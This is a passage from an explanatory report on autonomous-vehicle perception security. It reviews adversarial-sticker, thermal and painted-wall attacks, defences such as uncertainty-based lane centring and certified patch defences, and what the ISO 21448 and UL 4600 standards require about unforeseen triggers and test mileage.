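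A fusion system could also check whether its sensors' readings agree before it merges them. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that few examined fusion. They list the lack of defences based on consistency between sensors as a gap. Checking consistency is difficult because readings often differ even when there is no attack. A lidar may get few reflections from a distant pedestrian, and a camera may miss the same pedestrian in shadow.

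### Weak spots in other sensors

Two cameras can estimate distance by comparing the position of the same point in both images. If a pattern repeats, the software may match a point in one image with the wrong point in the other and calculate the wrong distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests in which this happened with several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. In one driving scenario, the error made part of a vehicle appear close enough to trigger a response such as braking.

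Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that regularly spaced objects such as fence bars can cause the same error with no attacker involved. The conventional algorithms failed as well, so a learned shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Her team changed those algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university's announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defence.

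Thermal cameras detect heat, which makes them attractive at night and in fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies including Zoox, Nuro and Waymo's trucking arm have fitted them to vehicles. The researchers tested three thermal cameras, three detectors and two models that fuse thermal and visible-light images. Stray heat disrupted the cameras' image processing before any detector received the picture. Pedestrian detection accuracy fell by 50% with thermal images alone and by 45% with fusion, so adding visible-light images recovered very little of the lost accuracy.

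In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the thermal system missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%. Some false obstacles remained in the image for minutes after the heat source had gone. Heat sources already in the environment can trigger the flaws, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026). The researchers did not report tests on the companies' own vehicles.

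The fusion rule also matters. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns that if a system relies on the thermal camera whenever the ordinary image is dark, a false heat signal can determine the result. Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead corrected the image processing. Their defences reduced the 50% loss of accuracy to 4% and removed all the false artefacts in their outdoor tests.

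### The painted wall

The best-known comparison of cameras and lidar is a YouTube video. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove his Tesla Model Y at a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* (George, 2025) reports that the Tesla hit the wall, while a Lexus with Luminar lidar stopped. The Tesla did better in some of Rober's other tests. According to Jalopnik, it stopped from 40 mph for a child-sized mannequin standing in the road.

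The Verge pointed out that Autopilot appeared to be off in parts of the video, that Rober had used several takes and that Luminar had promoted the result. Other critics noted that he had tested Autopilot, not Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD). Rober then published raw footage in which Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the impact. According to NDTV, he told critics that he didn't know why and that he hadn't touched the pedals. If the footage ran at 30 frames a second, Autopilot switched off a little over half a second before the crash, which doesn't explain why the car hadn't braked earlier.

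Kyle Paul, another Tesla owner, repeated the test with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y failed every time, and the driver had to brake. Carscoops adds that the car detected the wall only from inches away, possibly through its parking sensors. A newer Cybertruck, with better cameras and newer software, showed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself on every run.

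The Cybertruck's success shows that a car relying on cameras can detect such a wall. It doesn't show why the Cybertruck succeeded, because the two Teslas differed in both hardware and software. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) also notes that Paul's wall was less convincing than Rober's, and that fading daylight made it stand out more when the Cybertruck approached.

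### Cameras alone or many sensors?

Elon Musk defends Tesla's reliance on cameras by comparing it to how people drive. Cameras are also cheap, and they keep improving, as the difference between Paul's two cars suggests. Supporters of camera-only systems add that when sensors disagree, the car has to choose which to use and may choose badly. This argument gets some support from the fusion models that made errors because of misleading camera data, even though their lidar data was good.

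The case for several sensors is that lidar and radar measure distance, while a camera has to infer it. A painted wall or a projected pedestrian exploits that inference. People drive by sight, but they also draw on a general understanding of the world that a perception network may lack, and many specialists think a driverless car should be safer than a human driver anyway. The argument is more pressing now that Tesla's camera-only Cybercab carries passengers without a driver. InsideEVs reported that the service had reached Dallas in November 2026.

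The argument for multiple sensors is stronger when a vehicle has to judge how far away an object is or whether it is solid. The advantage depends on the software keeping the sensors' measurements independent enough to correct one another, which several of the research models failed to do. Whether a vehicle has multiple types of sensors matters much less for altered signs and false lane lines.

### Software that looks for signs of an attack

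The phantom detector that Nassi and colleagues trained needs only the car's existing camera. It combines the results of four small neural networks, which each check one aspect of a detected object: its light, its surface, its depth or whether it fits its surroundings. In the researchers' test data, the detector caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real objects. The team also tested it against adversarial examples aimed at the detector itself, a step many defence studies leave out.

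A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them on the road, where a false alarm could mean rejecting a real object, such as a child. If the detector makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 perfect results, for instance, it might still reject one real object in 1,000.

Other programs search the image for regions that look like adversarial patches, then blank or smooth them before detection. False alarms are a serious problem for these programs too. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 in an hour, so a program that wrongly flagged one picture in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Waiting until the program had flagged several pictures would reduce that number but slow the response. Streets are also full of harmless posters, graffiti and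 odd stickers that a program could mistake for patches.

Detection also has a poor record against attackers who know how the detector works. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and all ten failed once the attack took the method into account. Those methods dealt with small digital changes, so the result doesn't prove that every patch detector would fail, but a high detection rate against older attacks is weak evidence of security.

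### Steering by how uncertain the software is

A car can also limit the damage without identifying an attack. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, modified openpilot so that it drives more cautiously when its lane detection becomes uncertain. They add two kinds of uncertainty:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}.$$

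The network directly estimates the data term, which covers noise in the image. The model term covers situations unlike those in the training data. To estimate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image, randomly switching off different parts each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

When confidence is low, the modified system narrows the area in which the car may drive, gives more weight to the lane line detected with higher confidence, and slows the car down. It can also fall back on the highest-confidence result from the previous 0.35 seconds. The whole process still runs about 20 times a second.

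In a simulator, the dirty-road patches described earlier moved a car running the original openpilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave its lane. With the defence, the car moved only 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. The reduction ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, where the researchers could not change the car's speed, the reduction was about 67%.

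These are among the best results for any defence against road markings, but they come from simulations of a single type of attack. Jiao and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. They also did not measure how often the car would brake needlessly on worn or wet roads, where lane detection is uncertain even without an attack. As far as they knew in 2021, commercial driver-assistance systems did not account for perception uncertainty.

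### Training against attacks

Adversarial training tries to fix the network itself. In ordinary training, the network learns from pictures as they are. In adversarial training, it learns from the most damaging version of each picture that a simulated attacker can find. Yan and Yin give the usual formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \right].$$

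The inner part searches for an altered picture $x'$, within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, that maximizes the network's error $L$. The outer part adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to reduce that error. Training is slow because every step includes a simulated attack, and the network learns to resist only the kinds of change used in those attacks.

Cao and colleagues tried several defences against their altered objects. The best simple filter, which smooths the sensor data before detection, reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without affecting the detection of ordinary objects. Retraining the camera network with altered objects in its training data reduced the rate to 69%. Adversarial training did worst, with the attack still succeeding 95% of the time, probably because the team had to use a very weak simulated attacker to keep the computing time manageable. The result is a poor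 test of thorough adversarial training, but it illustrates how much computing time the method needs.

None of these defences would make the attack impractical. Cao and colleagues add that attackers who account for such filters are known to defeat them, though they left testing this with their own attack to future work. Zhou and colleagues caution that an adversarially trained network can still fail against a new type of attack.

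### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that no change to a particular image within a stated limit can alter the model's output. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, so it doesn't depend on testing against known attacks.

One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the network's most frequent answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that answer, $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the amount of noise. Yan and Yin give the size of the change that the answer can withstand as

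$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

A sticker can change the picture far more than that. One that covers 1,024 pixels and changes one colour value in each by 0.5 makes a total change of 16 on the same scale, which is 25 times the certified limit. More noise would raise the limit but also make the picture harder to recognise. Cao and colleagues also left certified defences out of their tests because the methods of the time covered small digital changes, and extending them to physical objects was an open problem.

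Patch certificates suit stickers better because they limit the area of the change but allow any colours within it. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of the picture in turn, so that at least one version hides the whole patch, and then compares the network's classifications. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it classified 83.9% of normal pictures correctly. For 62.1% of pictures, it could guarantee correct classification despite any square patch covering up to 2% of the picture. The rest have no guarantee, though an attack on them could still fail.

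The main drawback is slower processing. Xiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the strongest patch certificates typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an unprotected network. A car that processes 20 images a second would need enough computing power for 200 to 2,000, or would have to react more slowly. The ImageNet figures also apply to classifying whole photographs, whereas a car has to find objects of many sizes in a street. A patch on a sign close to the camera can exceed the certified size limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover a stop sign pictured on a billboard, because the network correctly recognizes the sign and the car's mistake is to obey it.

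### What car makers use

Sensor fusion is the only one of these defences that car makers advertise. Abrecht and colleagues list fusion and adversarial training as available mitigations for adversarial examples, but this doesn't confirm that any product on the road uses adversarial training. The papers on the phantom detector, the lane-centering defence and PatchCleanser describe tests on research systems and don't report that a car maker had adopted them. Makers may well have similar checks, but outsiders can judge those only by how the finished car behaves.

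## What does the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, require about unforeseen triggers?

ISO 21448 requires developers to search systematically for conditions that could mislead a car, deal with those they find, and show that the risk from those they have missed is acceptably low. It sets no figure for that risk and doesn't list triggers that every car must withstand. Developers usually estimate the remaining risk by counting hours or miles of test driving. This works for hazards that turn up at a steady rate, but it provides very little information about new triggers, such as a sticker that nobody has put up yet.

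### Harm with nothing broken

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers a gap left by the older ISO 26262 series. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error, and assumes that a car working as intended is safe. The 2022 standard's subject, SOTIF for short, is the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that does what its makers built it to do but isn't good enough. For example, a camera and its software can work exactly as built and still misread a sign. The 2022 standard's introduction lists poor perception of the surroundings among the causes of such risk, and adds that these causes matter particularly for machine learning.

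A preliminary version of the standard from 2019 covered only driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. The 2022 edition covers levels 1 to 5 as well as emergency systems such as automatic braking, and adds a clause on cars already in use. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

ISO sells the 181-page standard, and the free previews contain only the introduction, scope, definitions and table of contents, so most public information about its requirements comes from papers that paraphrase them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, gives the fullest summary. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US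 road safety regulator, describes the 2019 version, which differs in places. One catalogue entry lists the 2022 edition as current with no successor, though it might omit a revision at an early stage.

### From a faded sign to a crash

Suppose a car relies on its camera to stop at stop signs, and one sign has faded so badly that the detector misses it. ISO 21448 breaks the path from that sign to an injury into several steps.

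The car has a functional insufficiency before it reaches the junction. This is a gap in the specification if the developers never considered faded signs, or a gap in performance if they did but the detector can't reliably recognise them. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene activates the weakness, here the faded paint, perhaps together with a low sun. The detector then misses the sign. If nothing else in the car compensates for the error, the car drives on without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour.

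The hazardous behaviour causes harm only if the situation makes it dangerous, such as when traffic is crossing the junction, and it is not brought under control in time. A map that includes the stop sign could prevent the behaviour even when the detector misses the sign. The detector's weakness would then cause hazardous behaviour only in combination with another weakness, such as an out-of-date map. ISO calls this a multiple-point insufficiency.

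In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. A learned shortcut could cause the inaccuracy, but a developer can record and test the triggering condition without knowing why the network failed.

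Drivers can contribute to harm in two ways. Someone who uses a highway system in a town helps cause the hazardous behaviour, because the system doesn't react to stop signs. Someone who falls asleep while using a level 2 system doesn't cause the error but can no longer correct it. In an ISO example where a camera monitors the driver, someone is hurt only if one condition causes an error in the driving system and another causes an error in the camera while the driver isn't paying attention.

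### What falls outside the standard

ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats or "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A 2021 ISO draft gave the example of using an object in place of a hand to fool the sensor that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel.

ISO 21448 clearly covers a sign that is faded or partly hidden by a branch, because the standard includes the effects of a vehicle's surroundings. It is less clear whether it covers a pattern designed to fool a neural network. Such a pattern is also part of the surroundings, but ISO leaves attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and whether a sticker counts as such an attack depends on how one reads the security rules.

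The exclusion may matter less to engineers than to lawyers, because a crafted sticker that hides a stop sign from a detector also shows that the detector can miss a sign in plain view. Dirt or graffiti might expose the same weakness, which would make it a SOTIF problem regardless of the sticker's origin.

The standard covers some things outside the car, including map data and help from remote staff when these can create a hazard. This includes cases like one in Austin, where a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

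### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | The developers have tested faded stop signs, and the car stops at them |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | The developers know that the car misses stop signs against a low sun |
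| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | The car would miss a sign with a certain mark on it, but no developer has thought of that mark |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | The car would stop at a sign with a bird's nest on top, but no developer has thought of it |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful design change then moves it to Area 1. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an industry association's summary of a draft of the standard, describes the goal as proving that the car is safe in known scenarios and that other unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that nobody is likely to empty Area 3.

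Discovering a hazardous scenario does not by itself make a car safer. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its altered speed limit sign in 2019, but the affected cars still misread it. Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, the scenario would have moved from Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) to Area 2 (known and hazardous) and stayed there.

It is also unclear how specific a scenario must be before it counts as known. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in the 2019 version on how broadly to describe a trigger. A developer could list "damaged or altered sign" as a trigger, test a few dozen examples, and treat the scenario as known. Someone could still alter a sign in many other ways, and sticker research suggests that small differences between patterns can determine whether a detector fails.

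### What the clauses require

Clauses 5 to 13 contain the requirements, and the four annexes contain guidance. Clauses 5 and 6 require the developer to specify the system, identify the hazards it could create and decide how much risk is acceptable.

In practice, Clause 6 is stricter for driverless cars than for driver assistance. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a hazardous behaviour needs no further SOTIF work if people can generally control every hazard it creates, or if those hazards cause no harm. A misread speed limit might pass this test if it appears only on the dashboard, but it would not in a robotaxi. Becker and colleagues, studying a level 3 system, assumed that the driver would never intervene in time.

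The developer also chooses the acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk may remain. ISO lists several principles for choosing it, such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one, or reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Becker and colleagues warn that without a fixed minimum, the "reasonably practicable" principle could allow the release of a dangerous system because nobody had found an affordable fix.

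Clause 7 requires developers to search systematically for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, including in sensors, planning software, actuators and foreseeable misuse. They must then judge whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable. For the stop sign, this might mean listing everything that can change how a sign looks, from rust to snow, and estimating how the detector would respond.

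**Clause 8** applies if the response isn't good enough. The developer has to change the system but can choose how, such as by improving the detector, adding a map, limiting where the function works, or handing control to the driver. The changed design then goes back to the start of the process, since a fix can create new weaknesses.

**Clause 9** requires the developer to define a test strategy, justify the choice of methods and set validation targets, such as a number of hours without hazardous behaviour, that would show the car meets the acceptance criterion. The tests must sufficiently cover the scenarios the car can reasonably be expected to encounter in its lifetime. ASAM points out that the draft did not explain how to combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, although it considers the combination crucial.

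**Clause 10** covers known hazardous scenarios. The developer tests the sensors, planning software and actuators, then the whole vehicle, and evaluates the remaining risk. A car might pass every test of faded signs in daylight and fail at dusk, so the conditions of a test matter as much as its result. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines the conditions under which a lidar detector still meets its performance target.

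**Clause 11** requires the developer to show that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets the acceptance criterion. Exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests are recommended but not compulsory. The 2019 version recommended only that developers choose a length for such tests and explain the choice. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed generally saw this as a gap.

**Clause 12** requires a review of all this work and an argument that the car is safe enough, which is the basis for a recommendation on release. The argument is similar to the safety case that UL 4600 requires.

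Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring cars in use and checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. This may be the most valuable clause for unforeseen triggers, because it still applies when a new kind of mark appears years later. But monitoring helps only if it catches the error, and a car that misses a stop sign may log nothing unusual.

Most of these requirements concern the work a company does and its reasons for doing it, not a particular level of performance. Two companies could follow the standard, choose different acceptance criteria and release cars that differ considerably in how well they cope with a defaced sign. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, likewise found no unified criteria for judging whether SOTIF measures work.

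### How many hours are enough?

An annex to ISO 21448 gives a worked example of a test target, for an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. Betschinske and colleagues explain how it works. The developer starts from the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions,

$$B = \frac{M}{A},$$

where $M$ is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and $A$ is the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers in some country covered 600 billion kilometres and had 400,000 such collisions, $B$ would be 1.5 million kilometres. The braking system should then brake needlessly no more than once in that distance, or less often still if the developer adds a safety factor. This is cautious in one respect, because most needless braking causes no collision, as in the Tesla phantom-braking case.

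The developer next has to show that the car meets the target. The annex uses the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is $\lambda$ events per hour, the chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-\lambda N}$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at the 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

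$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The same rule, applied to test examples instead of hours, limits what a perfect test score proves about the phantom detector. The table shows how quickly the required testing grows.

| Target: no more than one event per | Hours needed without an event | Time for 100 cars driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
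| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | About 34 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

The same calculation works for distance. Becker and colleagues cite a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on American highways. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated system does no worse would take about 70 million miles without such a crash.

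Even these figures are optimistic. A single event during the test raises the bound from about $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$, so the test has to be 58% longer to support the same claim. A car that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing the original test without an event, and a car would have to be about 28 times better than the target to have a 90% chance. Becker and colleagues add that a design change may mean restarting the count, because it could have introduced new problems. If the count has to restart after each update, makers that update their software every few weeks would rarely finish the test.

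Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce test driving. Several had potential, but all had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and none could fully replace road tests. They also cited a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current level 2 systems. Applying the braking example's method to higher levels of automation would instead produce targets that nobody could meet.

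### Why mileage can't rule out a new sticker

The rate of hazardous events depends both on how often a car meets each trigger and on how it responds. If the car meets trigger $i$ on average $e_i$ times an hour, and each encounter has a probability $f_i$ of causing hazardous behaviour, the total rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i e_i f_i.$$

Test driving measures the sum. If nobody has yet placed a particular mark on a sign, that mark's $e_i$ is zero, so it adds nothing to the sum even if it would fool the car every time. A perfect record over 30 million hours therefore doesn't constrain $f_i$ for that mark.

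Suppose someone then puts the mark on a stop sign that 50 cars from one fleet pass each day, and all 50 miss the sign. If the fleet drives 60,000 hours a day, it now has one such error per 1,200 hours. That is more than 8,000 times the limit of one per 10 million hours that the test had supported. The developer's calculation was correct when it was made, but it relied on a constant error rate, which a person with a sticker can change overnight. It also relied on errors being independent, which is a poor assumption when cars running identical software pass the same sign.

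Accidental triggers cause a milder version of this problem. If there are 1,000 different hazardous conditions and a car meets each one once in a billion hours, together they cause one event per million hours. A test of 30 million hours would reveal about 30 of them, and fixing them all would lower the total rate by only 3%. Long test drives work well for finding common triggers and can measure the combined rate of rare ones, but they are a slow way to remove rare ones.

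A developer can directly estimate $f_i$ for a mark that no one has placed yet by creating candidate marks and testing how the car responds, as attack research does. The success rates from this research show what would happen if people met a trigger on the road, but not how often they will meet one.

### How researchers look for unknown triggers

Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on SOTIF published between 2018 and 2023. They list unknown scenarios among the main safety challenges, along with sensor limits, human factors and system complexity. Among the methods they compare, structured analysis needs experts, statistical models need good data, and automatic generation of test scenarios needs a lot of computing power. Software that recognises inputs unlike the training data can run in the car, but it needs careful tuning and may miss a crafted pattern.

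One newer method in the review does not require developers to predict triggers. Researchers insert errors into the output of perception and observe how the rest of the car responds. For example, a developer could delete a stop sign from the car's list of detected objects and check whether the map or the planner prevents a crash. The test is useful whether the real cause would be fading, fog or a sticker. However, experts must judge which errors are realistic, and the simulations take a lot of computing.

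Becker and colleagues did the most detailed public analysis of triggers for lane keeping. They studied a generic level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on highways but can ask a person to take over. They listed the known limits of each sensor and algorithm, then examined how each driving command could become unsafe in different circumstances. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 variables, many from federal records of fatal crashes. They identified 59 potential triggers related to the system's limits, 22 related to foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures.

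Several of the triggers resemble the road-marking attacks. The system might mistake skid marks or the remains of old markings for lane lines, or an exit ramp for a continuation of its lane. Careful analysis can therefore anticipate the general type of error that sent the Tesla into the oncoming lane. But the researchers ran no simulations or road tests, so the list doesn't show which triggers would mislead a car. Many of the countermeasures also leave the numerical threshold blank. The researchers thought it unlikely that any analysis would capture every trigger.

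The same study has a formula that helps to explain why confident errors are so dangerous at level 3. Let $P_1$ be the probability of meeting a trigger that requires the driver to take over, $P_2$ the probability that the system doesn't notice the problem, $P_3$ the probability that a driver without a warning fails to prevent harm, and $P_4$ the same probability for a driver with a warning. The risk is acceptable if it stays within a limit $F$:

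$$F \ge P_1\left[P_2P_3 + (1-P_2)P_4\right].$$

Suppose drivers fail 90% of the time without a warning and 5% of the time with one. If the system misses 10% of its own errors, the expression in brackets is 0.135. If it misses 95%, the expression is about 0.86, more than six times as high, even though the trigger is no more common. Fog may lower the system's confidence and prompt a warning, but a crafted sign can produce a wrong answer with full confidence, as the altered logos in *Rogue Signs* did. Becker and colleagues note that data for all four probabilities are not readily available and that the probabilities may not be independent.

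Attack methods can also find failures that involve no attacker. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a vehicle in a photograph unchanged and used an image generator to replace everything around it. They steered the generator towards backgrounds that caused errors in an object detector. The detector missed the vehicle, misclassified it or reported something that wasn't there in 6.58% of the generated images.

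Many of these scenes were ordinary. Fog, rain and low contrast often led to missed vehicles, while roadside trees and signs often caused false detections. In the examples the researchers tried, the failures persisted when they changed the car's colour or the season, which suggests the errors didn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The 6.58% isn't a failure rate for real roads, because the generator doesn't produce scenes in proportion to how often drivers meet them. The paper gives no figure for images made without the steering, so it is unclear how much the attack method helped.

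The failures were harder to explain than to find. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions on what might have misled the detector, based on a map of the image areas that influenced it. The captions described 99% of the car images correctly, but they identified errors with only 39% accuracy for images in which the detector had failed, and 17% for those in which it had not. A developer who relied on them would spend much of the time investigating errors that never happened.

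Researchers have begun to use AI agents for this search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that creates scenes in a simulator and records an Area 3 discovery whenever the navigation software breaks a safety limit. It saves a file with each discovery so that engineers can reproduce the scene, which is useful evidence for clause 7. The scenes vary in layout, with obstacles that hide things or narrow the path, but the system represents them as simple coordinates instead of detailed images, so it could find a dangerous position for a parked van but probably not a dangerous pattern on a sign.

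## What does UL 4600 ask a safety case to say about them?

UL 4600 requires the developer of a driverless vehicle to produce a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe even if its sensors supply misleading data or people tamper with its surroundings. The standard sets no minimum for how well a car must read a defaced sign. It is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it leaves out most of what matters for driver assistance.

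### Standardising the argument

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces the project to an event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the magazine that the aim was to standardise the safety case and leave the product to its makers.

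UL issued a second edition in March 2022 that revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. The third edition, from March 2023, added examples for self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's shop lists the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. That edition predates production cars with language-based driving models, but its requirements don't depend on any particular technology.

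Each clause sets a requirement and lists "prompt elements", topics for the developer to consider. The prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and some warn of common pitfalls. The prompts include lightning striking a moving car and black tyre treads lying on fresh black tarmac. Developers can skip prompts that don't apply to their vehicle, but can't skip one merely because it is awkward.

The prompts in UL 4600 identify questions to address but don't prescribe the answers. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A vehicle counts as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable as defined in its own safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that this gives the people who write the safety case a good deal of latitude.

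UL 4600 does highly recommend adding up the risks from all sources. If source $i$ leads to a loss with probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, a simple version of the total is

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i.$$

The combined risk of physical triggers matters because there are many kinds, each rare. A developer who judged them one at a time might accept them all, even if the total risk was too high.

The work that ISO 21448 requires can serve as evidence in the same safety case. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the two standards this way, with UL 4600 covering the overall argument.

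### Are stickers in scope?

Under the scope statement for the third edition (UL, 2023), the safety case has to consider misleading sensor data, biased training data, and risks that people create through accidental or malicious physical acts. The scope also includes physical attacks and foreseeable abuse. It excludes the details of information security, except for a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts on problems specific to autonomous vehicles.

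Putting a sticker on a stop sign to confuse cars is plainly a malicious physical act, but it fits the other categories less neatly. UL 4600's only example of a physical attack is damage to a sensor, and a camera records a stickered sign accurately before the network misreads the picture. An infrared laser that adds a false colour to the picture is a better example of misleading sensor data. Even so, UL 4600 is clearer on this point than ISO 21448, which excludes both cybersecurity threats and deliberate "feature abuse".

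UL was aware of the problem. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, UL's director of data science, David Wroth, cited small physical changes to known objects as an example of how AI systems can go wrong.

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, go further, stating that UL 4600 explicitly requires developers to assess the risk from adversarial attacks. They say the same of ISO 21448, which is hard to reconcile with that standard's exclusions, so their reading of the standards may be generous. It is easier to accept their main complaint, that neither the rules nor the research literature gives enough technical guidance on how to assess this risk.

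### Excluding a condition from the design domain

Developers can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain instead of building a car that copes with it, but they then have to argue that the exclusion doesn't create unacceptable risk.

UL illustrates the rule with snow. A developer excludes snow from the domain, but snow that nobody forecast could still fall during a trip, so the safety case has to cover it. The developer argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and presents evidence that snow is rare enough in the area for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable.

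This reasoning works much less well for altered signs. A car can probably detect snow, but a car fooled by an altered sign doesn't detect that it has left its domain, so it won't begin a safe stop. UL's other example, unpaved roads, is closer to the problem of altered signs. For unpaved roads, the developer relies on maps and geofencing, and also has to argue that the company will quickly identify roads that are temporarily unmarked during repaving. A developer who excluded altered signs would likewise need a way to find them that doesn't rely on the car, such as regular inspections.

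Koopman and Widen explain that the rule matters more without a driver because traditional safety engineering often relies on a human operator, such as a pilot, to stay within the intended conditions. A driverless car has to do that itself and respond safely when conditions change without warning.

### Evidence about perception

The most detailed public summary of UL 4600's perception requirements covers the December 2019 voting draft. According to the Internet Archive's catalogue entry for Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), most of the draft is identical to the first edition, though later editions may differ.

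According to Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the UL 4600 draft devotes three sections to sensing, perception and machine learning. To support the safety case's claim that perception performs acceptably, the developer must report at least how often the system misses real objects (false negatives) and how often it reports objects that aren't there (false positives). The draft doesn't prescribe how to test this.

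The two required measures fit the research on triggers fairly well, because hiding attacks cause false negatives and appearing attacks cause false positives. They fit misread numbers less well, because a simple count of missed and imaginary signs would not include an error like that of McAfee's Tesla, which detected the speed limit sign but misread the limit.

The larger difficulty is choosing what to test. A very low miss rate on ordinary signs doesn't show how well the system recognizes signs with stickers if the test set contains none. Measuring misses over video frames rather than whole drives can also change the result a great deal, as it did for Eykholt's stickers.

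### What happens when something unforeseen turns up

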